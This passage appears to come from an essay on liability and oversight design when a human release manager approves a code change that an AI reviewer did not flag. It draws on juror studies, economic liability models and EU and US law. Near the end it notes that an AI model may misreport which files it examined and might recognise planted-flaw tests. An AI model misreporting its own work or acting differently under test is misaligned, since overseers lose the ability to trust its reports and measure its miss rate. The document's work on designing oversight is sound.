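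The mammogram figures show how close a case can be. Of 100 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader would miss 29 when reading alone and 61 when reading with the AI. If the 29 are all among the 61, she would have caught the other 32 without the AI, which is 52% of those she missed. If proper care means reading as attentively as one would without AI, a patient would narrowly win on these averages under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". But with only ten readers, the true figure could easily be below 50%.

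Averages are therefore a poor way to judge a particular miss, and it would be better to test how visible this flaw was. A company could mix the defective change with ordinary ones and give them to several competent programmers who don't know what happened and can't see the AI's result. If nine out of ten find the flaw, the manager will struggle to call missing it an error that anyone could make, but if only one does, hindsight is probably making the flaw look more obvious than it was.

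### Blame for an earlier choice

Even if nobody in the manager's position could have noticed the flaw that afternoon, she may be to blame for getting into that position. The philosopher Holly Smith analysed cases like this in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He is doing what he thinks is best, but he doesn't know the treatment is dangerous because he hasn't read the journal that reported the danger. Smith focuses on his earlier failure to read the journal. She calls an act or omission like this, which leaves someone ignorant, a "benighting act".

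The release manager may have ignored an email explaining that the reviewer skips certain folders, muted its status messages because they were annoying, or turned down training on the tool. If one of these choices was careless and explains why she missed the flaw, it isn't much of an excuse that she had no way of knowing about the flaw that afternoon.

This reply has limits. The earlier choice must have been blameworthy, so she must have known, or been able to see, that it put people at risk. If she was ignorant then too, we have to look for an even earlier fault, and we may not find one. The choice must also be connected to the harm. A manager who skipped the training is not to blame for missing a flaw that the training would not have helped her find. And in many cases the benighting act will be someone else's, as when an employer keeps raising the manager's workload and she gradually stops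 reading unflagged changes as a result.

Smith also raised the harder question of whether someone like the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading. Suppose two managers ignore the email about the skipped folders. One approves a change that leaks the data of 10,000 customers, while the other happens to have no leak that year. They made the same choice for the same reasons, so it seems wrong to think much worse of one than of the other. That is a good reason to base workplace discipline more on the ignored email than on the size of the leak. Damages are different because only the first manager's customers need compensation.

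A warning about automation bias might weaken the manager's excuse, but a one-page notice shouldn't transfer much blame to the person who signs it, because people can be aware of a bias and still be unable to resist it. The clinicians in the knee trial had been warned about relying too much on the AI, and it still misled them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency. That requirement will apply to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from December 2027, and it probably won't cover the manager's code reviewer.

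Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act places the duty concerning awareness of automation bias on the developer, although psychologists have found that how an organisation sets up the work and motivates its staff also contributes to the bias. The deployer, which controls much of that, has to assign competent people to oversee the system, but the Act does not specifically require it to make them aware of the bias.

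### Overseers who absorb the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had little control. She calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

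This is partly because many people share control over such a system. Programmers, managers and purchasers each make decisions that seem minor at the time and are hard to reconstruct later. The operator's failure is the easiest to describe because she was there when the harm happened and her name is in the log. Htin applies the idea to the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash. He also describes social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it proves discriminatory.

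Htin concludes that if a law requires a person to do something that people cannot reliably do, it guarantees that she will eventually breach her duty. The release manager's job comes close to this, because she has less than ten minutes for each change and a careful reading takes half an hour. If her employer tells customers that a human approves every change, her signature reassures them without making them much safer, and it gives the company someone to blame.

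This is a strong argument against blaming only the overseer, but it doesn't show she is never to blame. Some overseers have real control. The Uber driver could have watched the road, even though her employer had made it harder to stay alert. As Baum and colleagues point out, holding a company responsible doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. There would also be little reason to employ overseers if they could always excuse themselves by blaming the system around them.

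The manager is in a moral crumple zone to the extent that she lacked the means to do what people now blame her for not doing. She needed enough time to read the change, access to the relevant information and the authority to stop the release. She had all three if she had two spare hours and a folder marked "never scanned", but if stopping to read would have made her miss her targets, her authority was only formal.

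### What mock jurors thought of a shared miss

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a professional was negligent. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues investigated how jurors might treat a doctor who missed something that an AI also missed. Their study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, recruited 1,334 US adults. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a cancer.

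The researchers randomly assigned the participants in each case to one of five versions of the story. Everyone then answered the same question, according to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025): "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The table gives the share who answered no, siding with the patient.

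| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the problem, people judged the radiologist slightly less harshly than when there was no AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either case. With roughly 130 people in each group, these results can't rule out an effect. In the brain bleed case, the true effect of a shared miss could plausibly be anything from an 18-point fall in support for the patient to a 6-point rise.

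Some accounts of the study make a shared miss sound more protective than it was. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* correctly reports that jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when he agreed with the AI than when he disagreed, but the radiologist who disagreed had rejected a correct warning. An overseer who wants the AI's silence to count in her favour needs a comparison with someone who had no AI, and that comparison showed a small advantage at best.

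Following an AI's recommendation may protect doctors more than relying on its silence. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, found that people judged a doctor less liable if he had accepted an AI's recommendation. The two experiments differ too much to compare their results directly, but a doctor who followed a recommendation can at least point to it as a reason for what he did.

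### What a 1% error rate told the jurors

Disclosing the AI's error rate made a bigger difference. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from 50% to 34% when they learned that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared were abnormal (the false omission rate, or residual risk). In the cancer case, the share fell by only seven points, which could be due to chance.

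This seems to help overseers who keep records. A release manager who can show that her AI reviewer had a low residual risk may persuade a jury that relying on it was reasonable. Bernstein offers a different explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. He thinks people tend to assume that AI is "magic" and gets everything right, and that they become more sympathetic to radiologists who make errors when they learn it doesn't.

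However, a 1% residual risk can describe a good tool or a poor one, depending on how common the problem is. Suppose 2% of scans show a bleed and the AI wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. By the formula for residual risk, an AI with a 1% rate misses 47% of the bleeds. An AI that never flagged anything would have a rate of 2%. If 20% of scans show a bleed, an AI with the same 1% rate misses only about 4% of them. A jury that hears only the 1% can't tell these tools apart, so a lawyer for the patient should make sure it also hears how common bleeds are in the scans.

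Participants judged radiologists most harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants then sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's findings were false alarms, presumably because this gave the radiologist a reason to doubt the warning. The same information reduced the share much less in the cancer case.

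Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that results like these encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. Release managers would have a similar incentive. If a manager wrongly overrides a flag, a jury may hold the record of that decision against her. If she approves an unflagged change without reading it, jurors may treat her much like someone who had no AI. She would then do best to spend her time on flags, even silly ones, and little on unflagged changes.

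Participants read short written cases, heard no witnesses and didn't discuss their verdicts with anyone. The results also may not apply outside the United States. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that in some legal systems, court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors determine liability. An expert may know how often radiologists miss a bleed of a given size, which the jurors in this study had to guess.

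### Does it help to look before the AI does?

The same researchers tested whether a different way of working would change jurors' minds. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the participants told about a single reading, 74.7% (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) of those told about two.

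In both versions the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had wrongly overruled it, so the experiment shows that reading twice can reduce the penalty for rejecting a correct warning. It didn't test how jurors would treat someone who relied on the AI's silence. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem too.

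Jurors may also be giving the procedure too much credit. The radiologist in the story made the same mistake twice, so the extra reading did not help the patient. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists sometimes received deliberately wrong AI results. Giving their own opinion first did little to stop the AI from misleading them. They followed the wrong result in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and it led them to revise their opinion in 34% of cases when they had already given one.

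An independent first reading would, however, give the release manager stronger evidence. If she had recorded her opinion of the change before seeing the AI's result, its silence could not have made her read it less carefully. She could then say that she looked properly and still missed the flaw, which is easier to accept than never having looked. She couldn't do this for all 1,000 changes, but she could for the few where a mistake would be most dangerous.

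## If the overseer is excused, who should bear the loss?

Suppose the leak costs customers $2 million and everyone agrees that the release manager should not have to pay. Whoever bears the loss instead, whether her employer, the AI's developer or the customers, will have the strongest reason to prevent the next leak.

### Excusing her need not excuse her employer

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the company itself did nothing wrong. If a court excuses the manager because she took reasonable care, a vicarious liability claim fails because she wasn't negligent. But if she was careless and is excused only because her employer forgives her or a statute protects her personally, the customers can usually still sue the company for her carelessness.

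The customers may also have a claim that doesn't depend on her conduct. The company gave her 1,000 changes a month, chose the reviewer and decided which folders it would skip. If a $10,000 test would have shown that the reviewer misses half of all encryption flaws, and such a flaw caused the leak, the company was probably negligent even if she wasn't. The facts that excuse her, such as her workload and an exemption nobody told her about, are often the customers' best evidence against her employer.

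A legislature that wants to protect overseers therefore has to word the protection carefully. Exempting employees from personal liability for approving an unflagged change leaves both claims against the company intact, but a rule that nobody is liable for the change would remove them.

### The case for each answer

The argument for always holding the overseer liable is that she is the last person who can stop the change. If she can't shift the blame, she may check more carefully, and courts don't have to work out why an AI stayed silent. But if she has $200,000 in savings, she can pay only a tenth of the loss, and owing more than she has gives her no further reason to be careful. She also can't hire more reviewers or replace the tool. Making her pay would confirm Elish's worry that the person nearest the accident takes the blame for the organisations behind it.

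In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which would put the loss on the deployer. When Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal held the airline responsible. Schneier thinks that excusing companies for faulty AI would give them a reason to replace human staff with systems that are cheaper and also relieve them of liability.

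This argument is strong in the release manager's case, because her company would have had to pay if a human reviewer it employed had carelessly missed the flaw. It is harder to decide when an AI has been careless. A court could ask whether a competent human reviewer would have caught the flaw, or it could make the company pay for every miss, which would be stricter than the rule for human staff. The second rule is simpler, but it might discourage companies from using a tool that prevents far more harm than it misses.

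Developers can fix a fault for all their customers at once. Suppose an AI reviewer overlooks one kind of flaw, which costs each of 12,000 organisations an average of $1,000 a year, and fixing the reviewer would cost $3 million. The fix would save $12 million a year. No single customer would pay for it, but a developer that had to cover the losses would. However, a developer that pays for misses and not for false alarms could protect itself by making the reviewer flag every change, which would make the reviewer useless.

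Finally, the customers could bear the loss. Negligence law often leaves it with them when everyone took reasonable care, and they benefit from software that is cheaper because nobody reads every line. This is easiest to accept when losses are small and lawsuits would cost more than they recovered, and much harder when customers couldn't inspect the code, didn't know about the arrangement and lost $2 million between them.

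### Would an excuse make overseers careless?

People tend to take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the law excused a manager whatever she did, she would have little reason to ask which folders the reviewer skips. But the threat of liability may make her protect herself instead of the customers.

In the earlier example, skipping the reading is reasonable because only one unflagged change in 100,000 causes a $2 million leak. The manager approves about 11,200 unflagged changes a year. If she had to pay for every leak, her expected liability would be about $224,000 a year, probably more than her salary.

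An overseer who had to bear the loss herself could hold back every change she has no time to read, which would halt most of the company's work. If her employer wouldn't allow that, she might sign off on changes she hasn't read, making her oversight nominal. Or she could demand that the company promise to cover any damages. A sensible employee would ask for this before taking the job, so the employer would bear the loss anyway.

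There is little direct evidence about which of these effects is largest. In the experiment described earlier, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but they did not face ruin if they made mistakes. An excuse that depends on what the overseer did seems better than either extreme, since she can earn it by taking care, but it works only if a court can tell whether she met the conditions.

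### When does operator liability help?

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, analyse this problem with an economic model. It has two parties, the developer of an AI and an "operator" who uses it. Applied to a code change, it works like this:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on making the AI more reliable. The operator can't see how much it spent.
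2. The operator buys the AI and receives a favourable or unfavourable result. A reliable result is always correct, and an unreliable one is no better than a coin toss.
3. She can pay to check the result. If it is unreliable, the check sometimes reveals this.
4. She releases the change or holds it. Holding it earns her nothing. Releasing it earns her a benefit, but if the change is dangerous, it harms other people and damages her reputation.

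The favourable result is the closest thing in the model to an AI reviewer's silence. Suppose the operator has just received one. If she is liable and releases the change without checking, her expected payoff is

V − b × (H + d)

where V is the benefit of releasing, b is the chance that the change is dangerous despite the favourable result, H is the harm to others and d is the damage to her reputation. If the developer is liable instead, H drops out of her calculation and her payoff is V − b × d.

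De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, H = 20 and d = 4. They assume 30% of cases are dangerous, a check costs 0.2 and it exposes 80% of unreliable results. If the AI is reliable half the time, b is 12.5%. A liable operator expects 1.0 from releasing without a check, but about 1.9 from checking and holding the change if the result proves unreliable, so she checks. If the developer is liable, she expects 3.5 from releasing without a check and at most 2.4 from checking and acting on what she finds, so she doesn't check.

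Making the developer liable also gives it a reason to invest in reliability. It has no other reason to, because operators can't see the improvement and so won't pay extra for it. The table applies the model's formulas to these numbers. Total value is the benefit of releases minus all harm, checking costs and investment, whoever bears them.

| Who pays for the harm | What the operator does after a favourable result | Total value if the AI starts out 50% reliable | Total value if it starts out 80% reliable |
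|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Checks, and holds the change if the result is unreliable | 1.12 | 2.04 |
| Developer | Releases without checking | 0.99 | 2.19 |
| Developer, but only if the operator checked | Checks, and releases whatever she finds | 0.86 | 2.05 |
| Nobody | Releases without checking | 0.60 | 1.92 |

Operator liability is better for the weaker AI because it gets the operator to check. Developer liability is better for the stronger AI because checking adds less than the developer's investment does. With these numbers, developer liability becomes the better rule at a starting reliability of about 65%. Above about 89%, the operator stops checking even if she is liable, so holding her liable achieves nothing. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that operator liability can be the better rule only if it induces checking, and they conclude that the best rule may change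 as AI improves.

The third row is the most relevant to overseers because it describes a conditional excuse. The operator escapes liability by checking, but in this version nobody else can find out what her check revealed. She therefore runs the check and releases the change even if it shows that the AI's result was worthless. A law that excused the release manager as long as she opened each file, whatever she saw there, could have the same effect. If a court could see the results of her checks, or if she cared enough about her reputation, she would act on what she found.

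The last row is a reason not to leave losses with the victims. Under that rule, the operator checks too little and the developer invests nothing, so the rule combines the weaknesses of the others.

These results depend heavily on assuming that the developer's investment is hidden. If operators could see how reliable each AI was, they would pay more for a better one, and operator liability would produce the right amount of both checking and investment. Whether the law should make deployers or developers pay may therefore depend on whether anyone publishes trustworthy miss rates.

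The model also doesn't fit the release manager exactly. Its operator makes the decision, keeps the benefit and can afford the damages, which is closer to her employer's position than to hers. Only 2% of her changes are defective, compared with 30% in the illustration. If the illustration's other numbers stay the same, releasing a change without review is worthwhile when the chance of danger is below one in six. For such low-risk activities, developer liability is always better than operator liability in the model.

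But this conclusion depends on a narrow idea of checking. In the model, the operator can learn only whether the AI's result was sound. If it wasn't, she is back to the original 2% risk and releases the change anyway, so checking is pointless. A real manager can read the code and find the flaw. The conclusion is a reason to hold developers liable for ordinary changes, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to read those changes.

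### Promising to pay more than the loss

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a different problem. Suppose the release manager's company sells software to a hospital and promises that a competent person reviews every change. The hospital can't see whether this is true, and a company whose overseers sign without reading can make the same promise. An honest company could distinguish itself by promising a large payment if its review fails, since a careless company would have to make that payment too often. In Bauer's model, the promise works only if it meets three conditions:

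- It is large enough to compensate the client on average, even though the client can't prove every failure. If a failure costs $100,000 and the hospital can prove half of such failures, the payment has to be at least $200,000. Proof is harder when the same AI model produced and checked the work.
- The company has enough money or insurance to pay it.
- A court would enforce it.

Courts often refuse to enforce contract penalties that exceed the actual loss. Since a 2015 Supreme Court decision, English law has allowed a larger sum if it is not out of all proportion to the recipient's legitimate interest. Bauer's penalty ceiling is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. If the ceiling is too low, a company cannot prove that its human oversight is real.

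Low expectations of enforcement can also keep the ceiling low. Bauer assumes that courts will recognise real oversight as a legitimate interest only where such promises would actually work, and they work only if people expect courts to enforce them. In his calibration for England, courts enforce four times the loss when they recognise the interest and only the loss itself when they don't. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss on average, about 46% of promises are large enough to work. Courts then enforce an average of 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38 times the loss, which raises expectations until they eventually reach four times the loss. If people expect only 1.5 times the loss, about 1% of promises work, the average falls to 1.03, and expectations soon settle at the loss itself. The threshold between these two outcomes is an initial expectation of about 1.77 times the loss.

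A shortage of insurance can push expectations below that dividing line. In Bauer's simulation, insurers withdraw cover until companies can pay only 1.5 times the loss. Expectations fall below the line within three periods and don't recover when the insurance returns.

Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports his main assumption about courts. He chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from data, so no one should rely on the 1.77 figure. Companies might also avoid the problem by drafting the payment as a price adjustment, which English courts don't review as a penalty. The model still gives a reason to let deployers accept more liability than ordinary damages, but this would help only clients with a contract, and the hospital's patients would need another claim.

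### What current law provides

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to making developers pay. It covers software, including AI systems, and imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Bauer notes that the directive also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

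A failure to warn can count towards a finding that software is defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and one factor is whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage has failed to do so. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is a simple example, and an AI reviewer sold to catch dangerous flaws arguably fits too. But one miss wouldn't necessarily make the reviewer defective. If its developer states that it catches a third of defects, nobody is entitled to expect it to catch everything. A developer that advertises "complete protection" may be held to a higher standard.

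The directive would probably not help the manager's customers with the leak, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally, but not a leak of personal data on its own. If the flaw had instead erased their family photos, the customers could have a claim against her employer as the manufacturer of the software. Her excuse would not affect that claim, because strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness. The customers might also sue the reviewer's developer, although courts have yet to decide whether the developer of a tool that checks a product can be liable for the product's flaws. If that claim succeeded, the developer could not reduce what it owed them by arguing that the manager should also have caught the flaw.

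The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims prove claims based on fault. It dropped the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules therefore depend mostly on national negligence law and data protection law.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The release manager's employer therefore can't blame the AI reviewer as if it were an independent person. The release manager can still argue that she took reasonable care, and a developer can still argue that someone else was also at fault.

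The proposed RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would move American law in developers' favour. It would protect them from civil claims over their AI's errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use it to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. The bill resembles a rule on prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient.

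The bill makes sense if the professional can actually check the AI and remains liable for failing to do so. But it could leave victims with nothing if the law also excuses the professional. Suppose an AI misses a brain bleed and the radiologist misses it too. The developer would be protected because a professional was in charge, and the radiologist might be excused because he reasonably relied on the AI. The patient would bear the whole loss unless he could sue the hospital. A legislature that passes one of these protections should check who is left to pay before it adds the other.

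### "Users can check for themselves"

The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) considered the developer's most obvious defence, that the user could have checked. Google's search engine had shown AI-written summaries that falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements, partly because they contained allegations that appeared in none of the linked sources.

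Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement doesn't normally escape liability just because readers could disprove it with further research. The summary was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link.

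The last point applies well to an AI reviewer. A developer that sells the tool as a way to avoid reading every change can't easily argue that users should have read them all. But the ruling gives the manager's customers only limited support, because their case differs in three ways. Google published false statements, while the reviewer said nothing. The publishers sought an order to stop the statements, not damages, and German law doesn't require fault for such an order. And people who search the web have no duty to check what they read, whereas checking is part of the manager's job.

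The judgment is also interim. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal.

### Dividing liability by what the interface disclosed

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes how to divide liability when a person follows an AI's advice. Under American law, a professional who relies on a specialist is expected to question the advice, but can do so properly only if the specialist is open about the limits of that advice. Yao would apply the same idea to AI. If the interface hid the system's uncertainty, the developer should be liable for the harm, for negligently giving false information to someone who relied on it. A person who ignored the uncertainty when the interface showed it and recommended a check should bear a share of the fault.

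Yao gives the example of the lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. If the system had presented the cases as if it had retrieved them from a database, the developer might be liable. If it had labelled them as unverified text, with an instruction to look them up, the lawyers would be mainly responsible. A court would decide by examining a log of what the system displayed and what the person did.

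For the release manager, this would mean distinguishing between two status entries. If the entry reads "review complete, no issues found" although the reviewer skipped the folder with the flaw, it seems right that the developer, or the employer that configured the tool, should bear more of the loss. If it reads "this folder was not reviewed" and she approves the change anyway, it seems right that she should have less of an excuse. The proposal also gives developers a reason to disclose what their tools can't do, which the model by De Chiara and colleagues suggests is valuable.

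The legal claim that Yao relies on fits pure silence less well, because it requires false information and a reviewer that posts nothing may not have given any. The claim also mainly protects the person who received the information. The customers never saw the status entry, so they would need a different claim.

Developers could also exploit the rule by attaching "AI can make mistakes, please verify" to every result. The warning is true, but the manager can't use it to decide which of her 933 unflagged changes to read. If it shifted liability to her, she would be worse off than if the developer had disclosed nothing. A court should therefore give weight to a disclosure only if it was specific enough to act on and the overseer had time to do so. Yao acknowledges the related problem that people get used to warnings and click through them, and notes that nobody has yet tested whether the proposed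 safeguards improve people's judgment.

Another difficulty is that the developer or deployer usually controls the logs that would show its own fault. Yao argues that courts should treat missing or incomplete logs as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping them. That would help the manager if her employer had kept no record of what the reviewer examined.

Dividing fault also doesn't guarantee that the customers get paid. Suppose a court assigns 60% of the $2 million to the reviewer's developer, a start-up that has gone bankrupt, and 40% to the manager's employer. If each company owes only its own share, the customers recover $800,000. If the law lets the customers collect the full amount from either company, the employer pays $2 million and bears the risk of having chosen a supplier that couldn't pay. Yao suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for cases in which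 nobody at fault can pay.

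## How should oversight be designed so that silence can be relied on?

Liability for a missed flaw often depends on facts that nobody recorded, such as which folders the AI reviewer skipped or how often it misses flaws. A company can establish most of these facts before anything goes wrong. The legal conditions of disclosure, competence, reasonableness and independence each suggest a measure the company could put in place, although every measure takes time or produces false alarms.

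### Reporting what the AI did not check

A negative report states what the AI checked, how it did so, and that it found nothing, so the release manager has less to guess. For one change, it might contain:

- **Examined:** 14 of the 16 files in the change.
- **Not examined:** two files in the payments folder, which a company rule exempts.
- **Looked for:** missing access checks, exposed personal data and unsafe handling of user input.
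- **Did not look for:** memory errors, or problems that depend on who can reach the server.
- **Result:** nothing above the threshold for commenting, and one minor concern about an extra field in a log.
- **Tested:** this version caught 90 of 100 planted flaws last month.

The ordinary software that runs the AI should fill in the lines about files and versions from its own records, because a language model may be wrong about what it examined. The company should also store the material that the AI received, because anyone investigating a missed flaw has to reconstruct the input, the prompt and the version of the tool. Williams (2026) makes the same point about faulty filings in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of how New York's courts regulate lawyers' use of AI.

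The line about minor concerns may be more useful than it looks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong software patches. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific functional concern but passed the patch anyway. In another 21 it only hedged, and in 106 it raised no concern. A manager who received only the verdicts would have seen the same silence in all 290 reviews, although in more than half of them the model had named a concern that she could have followed up. Some of those concerns may have been unrelated to the patch's actual fault.

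An assistant that reports more also gives its overseers more to read. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) analysed developers' feedback on CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, and found that 35.8% of the issues it raised were false positives. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study by Cihan and colleagues in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but took longer to finish their changes.

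Reading a report on each of the 933 unflagged changes, even at one minute each, would take the manager more than 15 hours a month, and she would probably stop reading them. The release system should therefore treat an unexamined file as a flag and hold the change until someone reads that file. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this kind of friction affects how much people rely on AI. The report then serves mainly as a record, which she needs to open only when something is missing.

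### Testing the reviewer with planted flaws

To measure the miss rate, a company could take 100 flaws from its own past incidents and insert them into copies of ordinary changes. It would send the copies through the same reviewer, settings and filters as real changes, then count how many warnings reach the manager's screen. A flaw counts as missed whether the AI overlooks it or the warning gets lost on the way. The company should repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model or someone changes the settings.

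The flaws used in a test also have to match those likely to occur in the work. The four reviewers in *CR-Bench* missed every memory defect but were good at finding structural defects and defects in how parts of a system connect, so a test made up mostly of those two kinds would have made them look much safer than they were.

Small tests can also mislead. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) looked for ways to make an AI review system catch more planted defects without making more false claims. The study used only eight cases, and the apparent improvement did not hold up after a correction for how results from the same case tend to be similar. Similarly, a company that plants 100 variations on eight old flaws has tested the reviewer on something closer to eight flaws than 100.

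Using real past flaws and mixing the copies with live work should make it harder for the AI to recognise the test, but the company should still assume that the true miss rate is probably higher than the measured one.

Before a company plants flaws to test whether an AI notices them, it also has to decide what counts as a flaw. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an AI system for choosing job candidates. Its developer treats it as a sign of unfairness if the selection rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but an overseer might reasonably conclude that the process was fair.

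### Reading a random sample of unflagged changes

A test with planted flaws covers only the flaws someone thought to plant. To find out which flaws the assistant misses in real work, the company can pick unflagged changes at random and have someone read them carefully.

Williams explains that sampling works when lawyers sort a fixed set of documents, because the set has a known size and each document is either relevant or not. A month's unflagged changes are similar. But sampling doesn't work for a single brief drafted by an AI, because the lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

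Suppose someone reads 300 unflagged changes and finds no defects. If a share r of all unflagged changes were defective, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be

(1 − r)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when r is 0.99%, so the 95% upper bound on the residual risk is about 1%. If the true risk were higher, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. The rule of three, a shortcut for samples with no defects, gives almost the same answer by dividing three by the sample size.

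Reading 300 changes at half an hour each takes 150 hours, nearly a month of full-time work. Spread over a year, that is 25 changes and 12.5 hours a month. The table shows what the company could learn from such a sample about the reviewers in the earlier examples.

| Reviewer | Residual risk | Defects expected in 300 unflagged changes | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of defects | 0.21% | 0.6 | 53% |
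| Catches 60% of defects | 0.85% | 2.6 | 8% |
| Never saw the relevant files | 2% | 6 | 0.2% |

A sample with no defects almost rules out a useless reviewer, but the reviewer that catches 60% of defects could still pass by luck. Requiring a perfect sample would also reject the best reviewer nearly half the time. If the sample contains one defect, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, which is a reason to read more changes but not necessarily to abandon the tool.

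These figures assume that whoever reads the sample finds every defect. If she catches half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the residual risk is below about 2%, which is no better than the risk before anyone reviewed the changes. The company can measure her catch rate by planting flaws in her sample. Kwon ran a similar check on the system that scored the study's results, which rejected all 12 fabricated claims about code and kept 11 of 12 real ones. Planted flaws may also keep the reader more alert, since she can't assume that every change in her sample is sound.

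The sample must also be random. In Kwon's study, one version of the review system made 178 claims with no known errors, which would put the upper bound on its error rate at about 2%. Kwon refused to use that figure because the claims were not independent and nobody had fully checked them all. A company that read every change from one busy week would also lack independent cases, since ten changes might share one programmer's misunderstanding. Drawing individual changes at random from the whole year avoids this problem.

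Frequent updates make sampling less informative. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the company will have read only 75 changes from each version, and a clean sample of 75 gives an upper bound of 3.9%. When a new version arrives, the company therefore has to rely mainly on planted tests, which take a night, whereas sampling takes a year. Sampling is better for detecting a slow decline or a kind of flaw that nobody had thought to plant.

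### Reading the most dangerous changes first

A person should always review some changes, even when the AI raises no concern. Changes to encryption, access rights or the customer database are candidates, because a mistake can do severe and irreversible harm. So are changes where the main danger is something the AI can't examine, or where a person is legally expected to make the judgment, as directors are expected to approve accounts. The company should list these changes in advance and keep the list short. If it covers half of all changes, the manager will need 250 hours a month to review them and will start skimming.

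She should read the listed changes and record her opinion before the system shows her the AI's result. The earlier experiments with jurors and radiologists suggest that this first look may be more useful for showing that she took care than for catching more flaws. The company could strengthen this step by requiring her to get a colleague's agreement before she drops an objection that the AI doesn't share.

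Overseers may welcome the requirement. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), about half of the developers said they had worried, after relying on AI review, that they had not looked closely enough at a change themselves.

None of this works if the manager has no time. Suppose 20 changes a month are on the list. Her work would then be:

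| Task | Changes per month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read what the AI flagged | 67 | 33.5 |
| Read the listed changes before seeing the AI's result | 20 | 10 |
| Read a random sample of unflagged changes | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 112 | 56 |

One person could realistically do this much work, whereas reading all 1,000 changes would take 500 hours. But if a company rule still exempts folders that 200 of the changes touch, reading those 200 would take another 100 hours, so the company would do better to end the exemption.

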